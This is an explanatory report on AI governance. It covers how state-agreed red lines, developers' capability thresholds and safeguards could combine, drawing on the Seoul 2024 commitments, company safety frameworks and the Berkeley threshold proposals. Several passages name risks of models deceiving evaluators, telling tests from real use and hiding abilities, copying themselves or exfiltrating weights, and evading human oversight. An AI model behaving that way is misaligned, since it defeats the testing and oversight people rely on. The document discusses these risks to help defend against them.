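# Combining government-agreed AI prohibitions with thresholds set by developers

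## The two approaches and how a hybrid would join them

Governments and AI developers both set limits on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Governments tend to name unacceptable uses or outcomes, such as help with building a biological weapon. Developers tend to publish lists of abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, states and companies separately promised to work out thresholds for severe risk, but how the two kinds of limit should fit together is still unsettled.

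One way to combine the two approaches is for states to agree on a short list of outcomes that must never happen, and for developers to decide which abilities bring a model too close to those outcomes and what protection each ability calls for. "Hybrid design" is a convenient term for this arrangement but not an established one. Most writers discuss one piece of it at a time and seldom name the whole.

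### Red lines, thresholds and safeguards

Four terms recur, and biological weapons can illustrate all of them.

A *red line* is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever protection is in place. For example, no AI system may help a malicious person to develop a biological weapon. Authors apply red lines to different things. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a 2025 article by members of its expert council on AI, separates unacceptable uses, which constrain people, from unacceptable behaviours, which constrain the system. A ban on use makes it an offence to ask a model for help with a pathogen, while a ban on behaviour requires the developer to build a model that refuses, even when a user tries to trick it. Other red lines apply to capabilities or to outcomes, such as a biological attack.

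A *risk threshold* is a limit stated as a probability and a severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company whose release of a model adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. A risk threshold would settle in advance whether that is too much. Risk above the threshold is *intolerable*, meaning that the developer should not build or release the model unless it first reduces the risk. Older industries use such numbers. American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

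A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which the developer must add protection or stop. In the example, it might be the point at which a model can guide someone with basic laboratory training through the production of a dangerous pathogen. Developers look for this point by testing the model, or by comparing people who work with it to people who work without it. The difference between the two groups is the model's *uplift*, which is how much using it increases a person's chance of causing harm. Ability is easier to measure than risk, but it is only a stand-in, because the danger also depends on how many people want such a weapon, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

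*Safeguards* are measures that lower the risk, such as filters that block questions about pathogens, monitoring of suspicious accounts, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer's *frontier safety framework* is the published document that ties safeguards to capability thresholds.

### Limits set by states alone

The first argument for having states set the limits is that they have more legitimacy than companies. Companies now decide implicitly, each time they release a model, how much to value a life and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as, ultimately, the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. States can also bind unwilling developers. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of international meetings of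 AI scientists, proposes that national regulators adopt globally aligned requirements and that access to world markets depend on an international audit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) goes further by proposing a treaty under which a network of public safety institutes could pause the development of models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

States can also demand a level of safety before anyone knows how to reach it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, compares this to nuclear power, where an operator must prove a very low probability of failure before starting a reactor. On this view, the required level depends on what humanity needs for its protection, not on what developers can currently achieve.

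The obvious weakness of government agreement is that it is slow. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. According to Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. Agreeing on numerical thresholds is harder still. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of existing rules in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that no one had published an authoritative, universally accepted set of AI thresholds since the Seoul summit.

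Prohibitions that states can agree on quickly are often vague. The World Economic Forum article says a red line should be clear, obviously justified and universal, but acknowledges that its own line against advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. Research by Rebecca Crootof, reported by the Washington think tank CNAS (2022), found that narrow weapons bans that clearly define what they permit are more likely to work. It also found that countries resist banning weapons with proven strategic value, so governments may resist AI prohibitions if they come to see advanced AI the same way.

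Precise red lines have drawbacks, however. An interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observed that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it drifts from the abstract danger that motivated it. Precise lines also become outdated. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model agreement on superintelligent AI, describes its own numerical limits as guesses that need further study, and suggests that such details might be kept outside the treaty text. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons separated prohibition from detail in this way. Each country settled the specifics of inspection with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and companies had no such role.

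### Limits set by developers alone

Developers know more than states about what their models can do and how customers use them, and they can revise a threshold without waiting for a legislature or a conference. But they lack the intelligence that governments hold about malicious actors and society's weak points, as Koessler and colleagues point out.

When developers set their own thresholds, the same company writes the rule, applies it and profits from passing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the published documents, found no evidence that one developer had consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators in choosing its risk tolerance, and gave that process 0%. It also called one of the developer's thresholds quite broad because it covers help to experts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Koessler and colleagues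 argue that a firm limit on risk gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, and that the estimates are uncertain enough to allow it. They suggest that regulators check the figures, or that companies have a different outside assessor evaluate each step of a biological attack, so that no assessor can steer the total.

Developers also measure added risk against different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes companies that compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk, a pattern the paper calls the "boiling frog". Suppose society would tolerate a yearly chance of a biological attack up to 0.1 percentage points higher than in a world without AI. If three successive models each add 0.04 points to the risk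 from the one before, each looks acceptable compared with its predecessor, but the total increase is 0.12 points, which is over the limit.

Finally, a voluntary limit binds only the developers that accept it. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that such limits reward companies that ignore them, because a company with stricter standards falls behind its rivals. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, tried to meet this objection without involving states. He proposed that developers adopt common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. One suggested measure for the limits is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text and falls as models improve. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, replied that Anthropic's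 models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. Each piece is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit for reasons unrelated to their ability. Pachocki also proposed using other measurements, but even developers willing to adopt limits do not yet have a common scale.

### The three parts of a hybrid

A hybrid design has three parts. The *floor* is the minimum set of prohibitions that every participating state and developer must respect and may exceed. The *translation step* is the reasoning that connects a forbidden outcome to a measurable level of capability. The third part is the developer's own capability thresholds and safeguards. In the running example, states forbid AI assistance in a biological attack. Someone then works out how much laboratory help a model can give before the chance of an attack rises too far, and the developer tests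 for that level and applies safeguards to any model that reaches it.

A hybrid could combine the legitimacy and reach of government agreements with the detail and speed of developers' own thresholds. But if the agreed prohibitions are vague, they might give official approval to thresholds that companies still write themselves, and companies would still decide whether they had crossed them.

Koessler and colleagues come close to describing the whole arrangement. They want risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and capability thresholds to drive most day-to-day decisions. They also consider having regulators mandate the risk thresholds while companies set the capability thresholds. Regulators would then not have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date, but they would have to check each company's risk estimates, perhaps by producing their own. Other proposals are narrower.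 For example, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* focuses on getting governments to agree on international, standardised thresholds.

Most of the disagreement is about the translation step, rather than about which broad risks a floor should cover. The UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD gathered experts at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. The resulting account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, notes that developers' frameworks already address a similar group of risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems acting autonomously. But several participants found it hard to translate between a limit on risk and a limit on capability.

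The biological example shows why. Two developers can accept the same prohibition in good faith, yet one may act when a model helps novices while the other waits until it helps trained biologists, and neither has broken the rule. Deciding which of them is right would require knowing how many novices would try, where they would otherwise fail and how much the model changes that. For this reason, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that a capability is a source of risk and not itself a risk. They also find that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. Adding a number to the floor does not solve this problem. California's law on frontier models concerns risks of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but an engineer cannot work out from those figures which test score should halt a release.

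Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could possibly lead to mass harm, without asking how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict. Loose estimates and drifting baselines make them too lax. The Paris participants regarded thresholds as full of value judgements, which precise-looking probabilities can conceal.

Some people object to the floor itself. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* were divided over whether red lines are an effective tool at all. One foresaw "a nightmare" in getting people to verify compliance, and another feared that lines drawn too early would hold back beneficial work. These worries are serious, but they apply much less to a short floor that covers only outcomes almost everyone rejects than to a long or premature list. A short floor also leaves more work for the translation step.

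### Six questions for comparing the cases

Existing promises, laws and proposals fill in the three parts very differently. Readers can compare them by asking six questions, several of which overlap with those Fauchet asks the industry.

1. **Whom does the arrangement bind?** A treaty can cover every company in the countries that join it, while a pledge covers its signatories. Company thresholds do not bind military and intelligence programmes.
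2. **Can anyone measure whether a model breaches the floor?** "Power-seeking" by an AI system is hard to test for. Copying itself without human approval is easier, because it involves identifiable actions.
3. **Who judges whether a developer's thresholds satisfy the floor?** The judge may be the developer, an auditor it pays, or a public body with the staff and access to check the reasoning.
4. **Can a developer loosen its thresholds alone?** If so, a rival's release may be reason enough to do it.
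5. **What follows a breach?** Possible answers run from a notice to the company's board, through extra testing, to a regulator's veto. The Paris discussion left this question open.
6. **How fast can the parties revise each part?** Fauchet expects any standard agreed today to need another look within a year or two, which is quick for a treaty and slow for a company. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) proposes using evidence from AI incidents to keep red lines current, which presupposes that somebody collects the reports and has the authority to act on them.

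## The Seoul summit of 2024: parallel promises by states and companies

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired, governments and AI companies each took on one part of something close to a hybrid design. On 21 May, sixteen companies promised to set limits on the risks of their own models. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to identify when such risks become severe. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, which the UK government issued as a press release, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that companies would establish the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

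The states and companies had the same deadline, the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Ten of the sixteen companies have since published the safety framework they promised, although several have weakened their commitments on what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Governments do not appear to have published any common thresholds.

### What the ministers promised

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to evade human oversight, for example by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without human permission. This is the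 closest the governments came to setting a minimum standard, but they did not prohibit any of these capabilities.

The governments also committed to less than the publicity implied. The UK press release reported an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds". In the Ministerial Statement, governments planned to identify thresholds with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. A country could keep that promise by taking part in discussions, without adopting any threshold.

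The list is narrower than the one most developers use, since it omits cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. It covers only help to non-state actors, so a model that assisted a government's weapons programme would fall outside it. The ministers' promise to set up risk management frameworks likewise applies to models that are commercially or publicly available.

On chemical and biological weapons, the ministers could rely on existing law. They affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and a Security Council resolution on keeping such weapons from non-state actors. Nearly every state already accepts these prohibitions, but they do not specify how much laboratory help a chatbot may give. The step of translating a prohibition into a threshold is therefore missing even for the harm on which international law is clearest.

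### What the companies promised

The companies accepted more demanding terms than the states did. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, commit each signatory to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to monitor how close its models come to those thresholds, and to explain how it chose them. Each signatory also promised to continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could achieve that.

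On its own, that last clause is a firm promise to stop, but how much it requires depends on where each company sets its thresholds. The companies did not agree on which harms count as severe, and their text mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of human oversight. Like the two developers in the earlier biological example, signatories could keep the same promise and stop at very different points.

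The companies also defined "threshold" loosely. A signatory may base one on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. The choice affects what the promise to stop means. Filters and monitoring can make a model less likely to help someone produce a pathogen, but they don't change its underlying ability. A company with a risk threshold can therefore bring a model back under the limit by adding filters, while a company with a capability threshold has to decide separately whether its filters are good enough. The Commitments contain no test for that decision.

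### Where the two texts meet

The companies' text links thresholds to governments in two ways. Thresholds "should be defined with input from trusted actors", including the company's home government "as appropriate", which leaves a company free to conclude that it needs no input from that government. In another press release, the UK government put this more firmly, reporting that leading developers would take input from governments and safety institutes. Thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements to which the home government is a party.

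The link to international agreements matters more for a hybrid design, because if governments had later agreed on common thresholds, the companies would already have accepted that theirs should match. The home governments of fifteen of the sixteen companies signed the Ministerial Statement. The exception is Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), which is based in China. Chinese officials attended the summit, but China did not sign.

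The ministers did not mention the Commitments in their Statement, and they did not promise to review the companies' frameworks or judge whether a threshold was strict enough. They reaffirmed "the particular responsibility of developers" for the safety of their systems. The companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and frameworks, so a company could keep this promise by stating that no outsiders take part.

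The companies also noted that their approaches to all eight commitments, including the promise to stop, might evolve, and said they would publish any updates with reasons. A signatory can therefore loosen a threshold on its own, provided it publishes the change and explains it.

### What experts thought of joint thresholds

Soon after the summit, the OECD and researchers from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) invited 379 experts to a survey on AI thresholds, and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* how far participants agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Five of the statements concerned who should set thresholds.

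| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | -1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The statement about governments and companies together described a hybrid design almost exactly. In its example, governments would set "the outer bounds" and give general guidance, while companies would set individual thresholds. On average, experts were neutral on it. It was not among the five statements that divided them most, so the score probably reflects lukewarm answers more than a split between supporters and opponents.

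Participants' other answers suggest why panels scored so much higher. The second-highest score in the survey, 1.54, went to the statement that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set, and participants also worried that companies might play down risks to stay below a limit (1.44). Dividing the work between a regulator and the firms it regulates doesn't bring in anyone independent of both. The highest score, 1.56, went to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and enforceability by governments scored 1.46. The Seoul texts provide for neither enforcement nor routine outside verification.

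Private-sector participants were neutral (-0.08) on whether companies should derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds, while other participants leaned in favour (0.70). Private-sector participants were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). On the promise to stop, participants as a whole agreed that a company should pause if a model crosses a capability threshold and the company cannot put adequate mitigations in place (0.83). They were evenly balanced (0.00) on turning risk thresholds into a strict rule for deployment, mainly because they did not trust current estimates of risk.

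These figures are a rough guide. Only 116 people finished the questionnaire, and between 126 and 128 answered the questions on who should set thresholds. About 61% of those who gave a location were in the United States, Britain or France, and about 22% worked in the private sector. Some participants objected that the questions assumed thresholds to be useful or treated greater capability as greater risk. Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive and report only descriptive statistics. The experts answered before the Paris deadline and the largest changes to company frameworks, so they could not take into account how either promise had worked out.

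### The governments' search for common thresholds

Ministers had hoped to have proposals by the Paris summit. An expert session that the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD held there shows the state of the work by then. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, met representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. The three domains that developers' frameworks already share, which include cyberattacks, go beyond the ministers' list.

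According to the account of the Paris session, participants warned against holding every domain to the same standard, because cybercrime is an established problem with a record to study, whereas the risks of autonomous AI are newer and harder to document. They also warned against groupthink, since developers may watch the same three domains because they share the same expertise. Participants wanted regular reassessment against a broader range of possible harms.

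Measurement was harder to agree on. Participants thought a threshold was useful when a model could be tested against it. This favours capability thresholds, because governments can run the tests as well as developers. Risk is harder to estimate because frontier models keep changing, have few past accidents to learn from and serve many purposes. Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Participants particularly valued studies with human users, because these can reveal unknown risks as well as track known ones. Uncertainty about how to model risk had already led organisations to set thresholds in different ways. The organisers closed with a list of questions for further research, including how to make thresholds harder to game and how to build consensus on them.

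That list fell short of a set of proposals for ministers. In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues still found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them, and the 2026 study of cyber thresholds discussed earlier found no universally accepted set. The India summit of February 2026 does not appear to have produced common thresholds either. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, found that these calls depended on companies in several countries stopping at the same time, and that the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

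Governments can act without an agreed threshold. When Anthropic publicly released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, using export controls and citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Unlike the Seoul process, such orders are fast and binding. But developers cannot set their thresholds in advance to match an order issued after release, and other countries have no say in it.

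### How many companies published a framework

Companies have a better record than governments, at least in the number of documents. Four more organisations joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments after the summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The UK government last updated its page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in February 2025, to add signatories.

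METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two are Magic and Nvidia. Six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

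METR's list is undated, but its total of twelve companies seems not to have changed. Williams and Freund also counted twelve in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* in early 2026. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still advising Mistral and Z.ai to publish full frameworks.

The signatories of the Commitments agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which graded all twelve published frameworks, found promises so vague that it is difficult to determine whether companies have kept them. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 54%, three times the current median. This gap suggests that companies could fix many weaknesses now, without waiting for better science. In an extreme case, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached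 threshold to a decision about deployment.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and has since kept a public log of changes that readers can use to follow individual thresholds over time.

In May 2024 the ministers recognised autonomous replication and adaptation, an AI system's ability to copy itself and adjust to new conditions, as a possible source of severe risk. Anthropic's policy then had a threshold for this ability that automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced it with a "checkpoint", which prompts further testing and faster preparation. According to the log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company did so because replication at the levels it had first considered did not call for the stronger safeguards. That may well be right,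 but the link between the two Seoul texts had no visible effect on the decision, because the ministers had described the risk without setting a level for companies to align with.

The promise to stop lasted longer, and the introduction to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment to hold back potentially catastrophic models until safeguards kept risks at acceptable levels, closely matching the promise made in Seoul. Version 3.0, the rewrite of February 2026, removed this commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, security strong enough to keep state-level attackers from stealing model weights moved into the recommendations. Williams and Freund note that the new policy also dropped radiological and nuclear risks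 without explanation, but that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic's main reason resembles Fauchet's objection to voluntary limits, with the added claim that a careful developer loses its ability to do safety research if it falls behind. Its second reason concerns measurement. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

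An episode from the same month shows how much room that incentive had to work. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had mitigated the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic replaced the threshold and dropped the obligation. The timing does not establish a motive, but Anthropic both wrote the rule and judged whether the threshold had been crossed.

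People disagree about how binding the old promise was. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

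Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to Anthropic's change to its promise, but came to support it. They reasoned that Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had left the promise in place and honoured it. If it had left the promise in place but used the escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk. They preferred an open change accompanied by new forms of disclosure, such as regular reports on the overall risk from the company's models. But they also thought that a real pause would have sent a stronger signal than any report can, and that the new disclosures rely largely on what the company says about itself. They feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse.

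Anthropic's explanation bears on the hybrid design because governments never set the common limit that would have spread the burden of a pause across developers. Anthropic concludes that its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. On this account, the companies' part of the Seoul arrangement weakened partly because the governments' part was missing. That is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to continue, and Williams and Freund point out that a company that believes this argument should campaign harder for regulation.

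### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In an August 2025 survey report, Schuett and colleagues wrote that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already contained commitments to pause when a model crosses a capability threshold and adequate mitigations are not available. Less than a year later, the Future of Life Institute reported that all three, together with Meta, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now made a pause conditional on what competitors do. Williams and Freund had feared this outcome, although it does not follow that Anthropic's rewrite caused the other companies' changes.

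The institute also found changes in the other direction. Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and models used only inside the company. Meta had described its risks in more detail. The frameworks therefore cover more than before, but the companies promise less about what they will do on reaching a limit.

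Another weakness was the limited or unclear authority of safety bodies inside the companies. At OpenAI, leadership can override the internal group that advises on safety. At Google DeepMind, the institute could not establish which body, if any, can halt a release independently of executives. These judgements come from a panel of seven reviewers using evidence up to early June 2026. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence, so the grades partly reflect a view about policy. The reported changes to pause pledges are easier to check than the grades, because the frameworks are public.

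### A threshold reached

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other in its policy, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met the threshold. Since April 2026, the test has been roughly whether AI has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year at the baseline pace, so effective scale grows 9 times. At double the pace, two such years of progress happen in one, so effective scale grows 9 × 9, or 81 times.

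In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the test. It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors offset the gain, so that the overall pace stayed constant or fell. The aim was to catch the start of a loop in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

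*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In documentation dated a day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner finds the two statements compatible because the documentation concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

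Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the July policy it must pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. A stricter standard requires an argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic applies that standard to itself only under certain conditions. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay development until it can make the argument. If all competitors with comparable models can already make it, Anthropic will match them. If some rivals are close behind and less careful, the situation it considers most worrying, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic.

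Later that month, the company's chief executive announced that it would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the delay as voluntary, alongside proposed principles for AI legislation that would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

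## Turning a forbidden outcome into a developer's threshold

The Seoul texts left a gap between the harms ministers named and the thresholds companies promised. Koessler and colleagues, writing in 2024 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), set out a method that could close this gap by starting from the harm. First, someone decides how much risk is acceptable and works out which model abilities would push the risk past that level. Developers then test their models for those abilities and base most of their decisions on the results.

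### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Besides a number, a risk threshold must specify which attacks it covers, over what period and where, and when a harm counts as caused by the model. A period of twelve months would suit a company's yearly planning, but a project to build a biological weapon may take several years and so fall outside it. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking whether the harm would have happened without the model, and perhaps counting only direct effects. If only direct effects counted, an attack by a user would be included, but the hardship of a worker who loses a job to AI would not.

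How strict a threshold should be depends on how many kinds of harm it covers. American regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. By the same reasoning, a threshold for biological attacks alone should be stricter than one covering all the attacks that AI might assist.

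Regulators in other industries have mostly copied their acceptable risk levels from one another, and many accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual. Some tighten the limit faster than the harm grows. Dutch nuclear guidance requires an accident that would kill ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. Perhaps no other industry offers benefits comparable to AI's, so Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to compare AI's costs and benefits from scratch.

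The next step is to build a *risk model*, a map of the pathways that lead from a model's abilities to the harm. The technology has too many uses to map completely, so the method begins with a few key scenarios. The risk model then shows roughly which level of ability would take the risk over the threshold, and which safeguards would bring it back under. Near misses, small incidents and past trends can inform that judgement. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold, and once a model reaches it, the developer must apply the safeguards.

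Koessler and colleagues want developers to rely mainly on capability thresholds because risk estimates are still poor, while capability tests are much less uncertain. But capability thresholds may be arbitrary if nobody has checked them against an estimate of harm. A company could accept far more danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Expressing both risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, would reveal the difference. Setting the acceptable level of risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready to sell, that whatever risk it poses is fine.

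In their view, regulators should ideally set the risk threshold. The harm from an attack falls mostly on people outside the company, so the company has too little reason to take it into account. Until regulators act, companies should set their own thresholds.

Koessler and colleagues also say that a risk threshold should inform decisions without determining them. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows more risk than it meant to accept, and still keep it because the capability brings large benefits or the risk estimate looks unreliable. That is sensible advice for a company that sets both thresholds itself, but it fits a hybrid design less well, because a government-agreed floor should bind developers even when they think the benefits justify crossing it. If estimates improve, risk thresholds could take on a more direct role.

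### Thresholds from Berkeley

The GovAI method does not specify the thresholds. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed some in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Their recommendations cover eight kinds of risk.

| Risk | Examples of a recommended threshold |
|---|---|
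| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature or manuals for planning or carrying out an attack |
| Cyberattacks | The model can help to create novel or highly sophisticated attacks |
| Autonomy | The model can copy itself or smuggle out its own weights |
| Persuasion and manipulation | The model makes fraud or identity theft outpace existing techniques |
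| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive the people who evaluate it |
| Toxicity | The model produces illegal content on request |
| Discrimination | Bias exceeds accepted industry standards and causes substantially unequal outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | The system can displace many jobs without adequate support, leaving large groups destitute |

Most of these leave room for argument over words such as "substantially". They also cover a much wider range than the list ministers adopted in Seoul, and some of the added categories would be hard to put into an international floor. Raman and colleagues themselves argue that risk tolerance varies between countries, because damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic for a poorer one.

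For weapons, the Berkeley group goes further and sets numerical thresholds. A model poses an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success at any stage of an attack by at least 25 percentage points, if it improves the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan by the same amount, or if it takes a novice halfway to expert level, provided that the novice's gain is at least 10 points. The halfway mark is a deliberate safety margin. Anthropic's comparable red line at the time was a model that brought a non-expert all the way to expert level, and the Berkeley group wanted developers to act sooner, when the increase in risk is "substantial" but not yet "severe".

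If any detectable gain counted as intolerable, developers would have a reason not to look for small gains, so Raman and colleagues treat a small gain as a prompt for more testing. If a study is too small to show which side of the threshold a model falls on, they want the developer to run a larger one.

Their other numerical threshold concerns how often a model can tell an evaluation from real use. Random guessing would be right about half the time. If a model is right at least 60% of the time, they would treat it as an intolerable risk unless strong evidence showed that its goals were sound, because it could hide dangerous abilities during testing and so undermine every capability threshold that depends on tests. Raman and colleagues have high confidence in the general rule against models that deceive their evaluators but much less in the 60% figure. A model could stay below it, for instance,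 by answering at random even when it knew the right answer.

The group divides the work much as a hybrid design does. Governments decide how severe a harm society will tolerate, and hire staff able to check what companies tell them. Frontier developers estimate the risk of single catastrophic events and must show that a model is safe, so that regulators don't have to prove it is dangerous. Researchers and civil society assess harms that build up slowly. The group cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds, which fits the support for mixed panels in the survey after Seoul.

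Later that year Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, gave an example of what they wanted to change. In March 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. Google had set the threshold, and it alone judged how close the model had come and chose the response. Newman and colleagues want independent bodies to help set thresholds as well as test models. They doubt that cross-industry groups are independent, because leading developers provide nearly all of their funding.

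### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a floor could become a threshold, and where two careful developers could part ways. Suppose that states agree that AI may add at most 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a mass-casualty attack. Ten developers share this allowance equally, so each may add 1 in 100,000 a year. The risk that one developer adds is roughly:

*attempted attacks per year × share of attempts that use its model × uplift per attempt*

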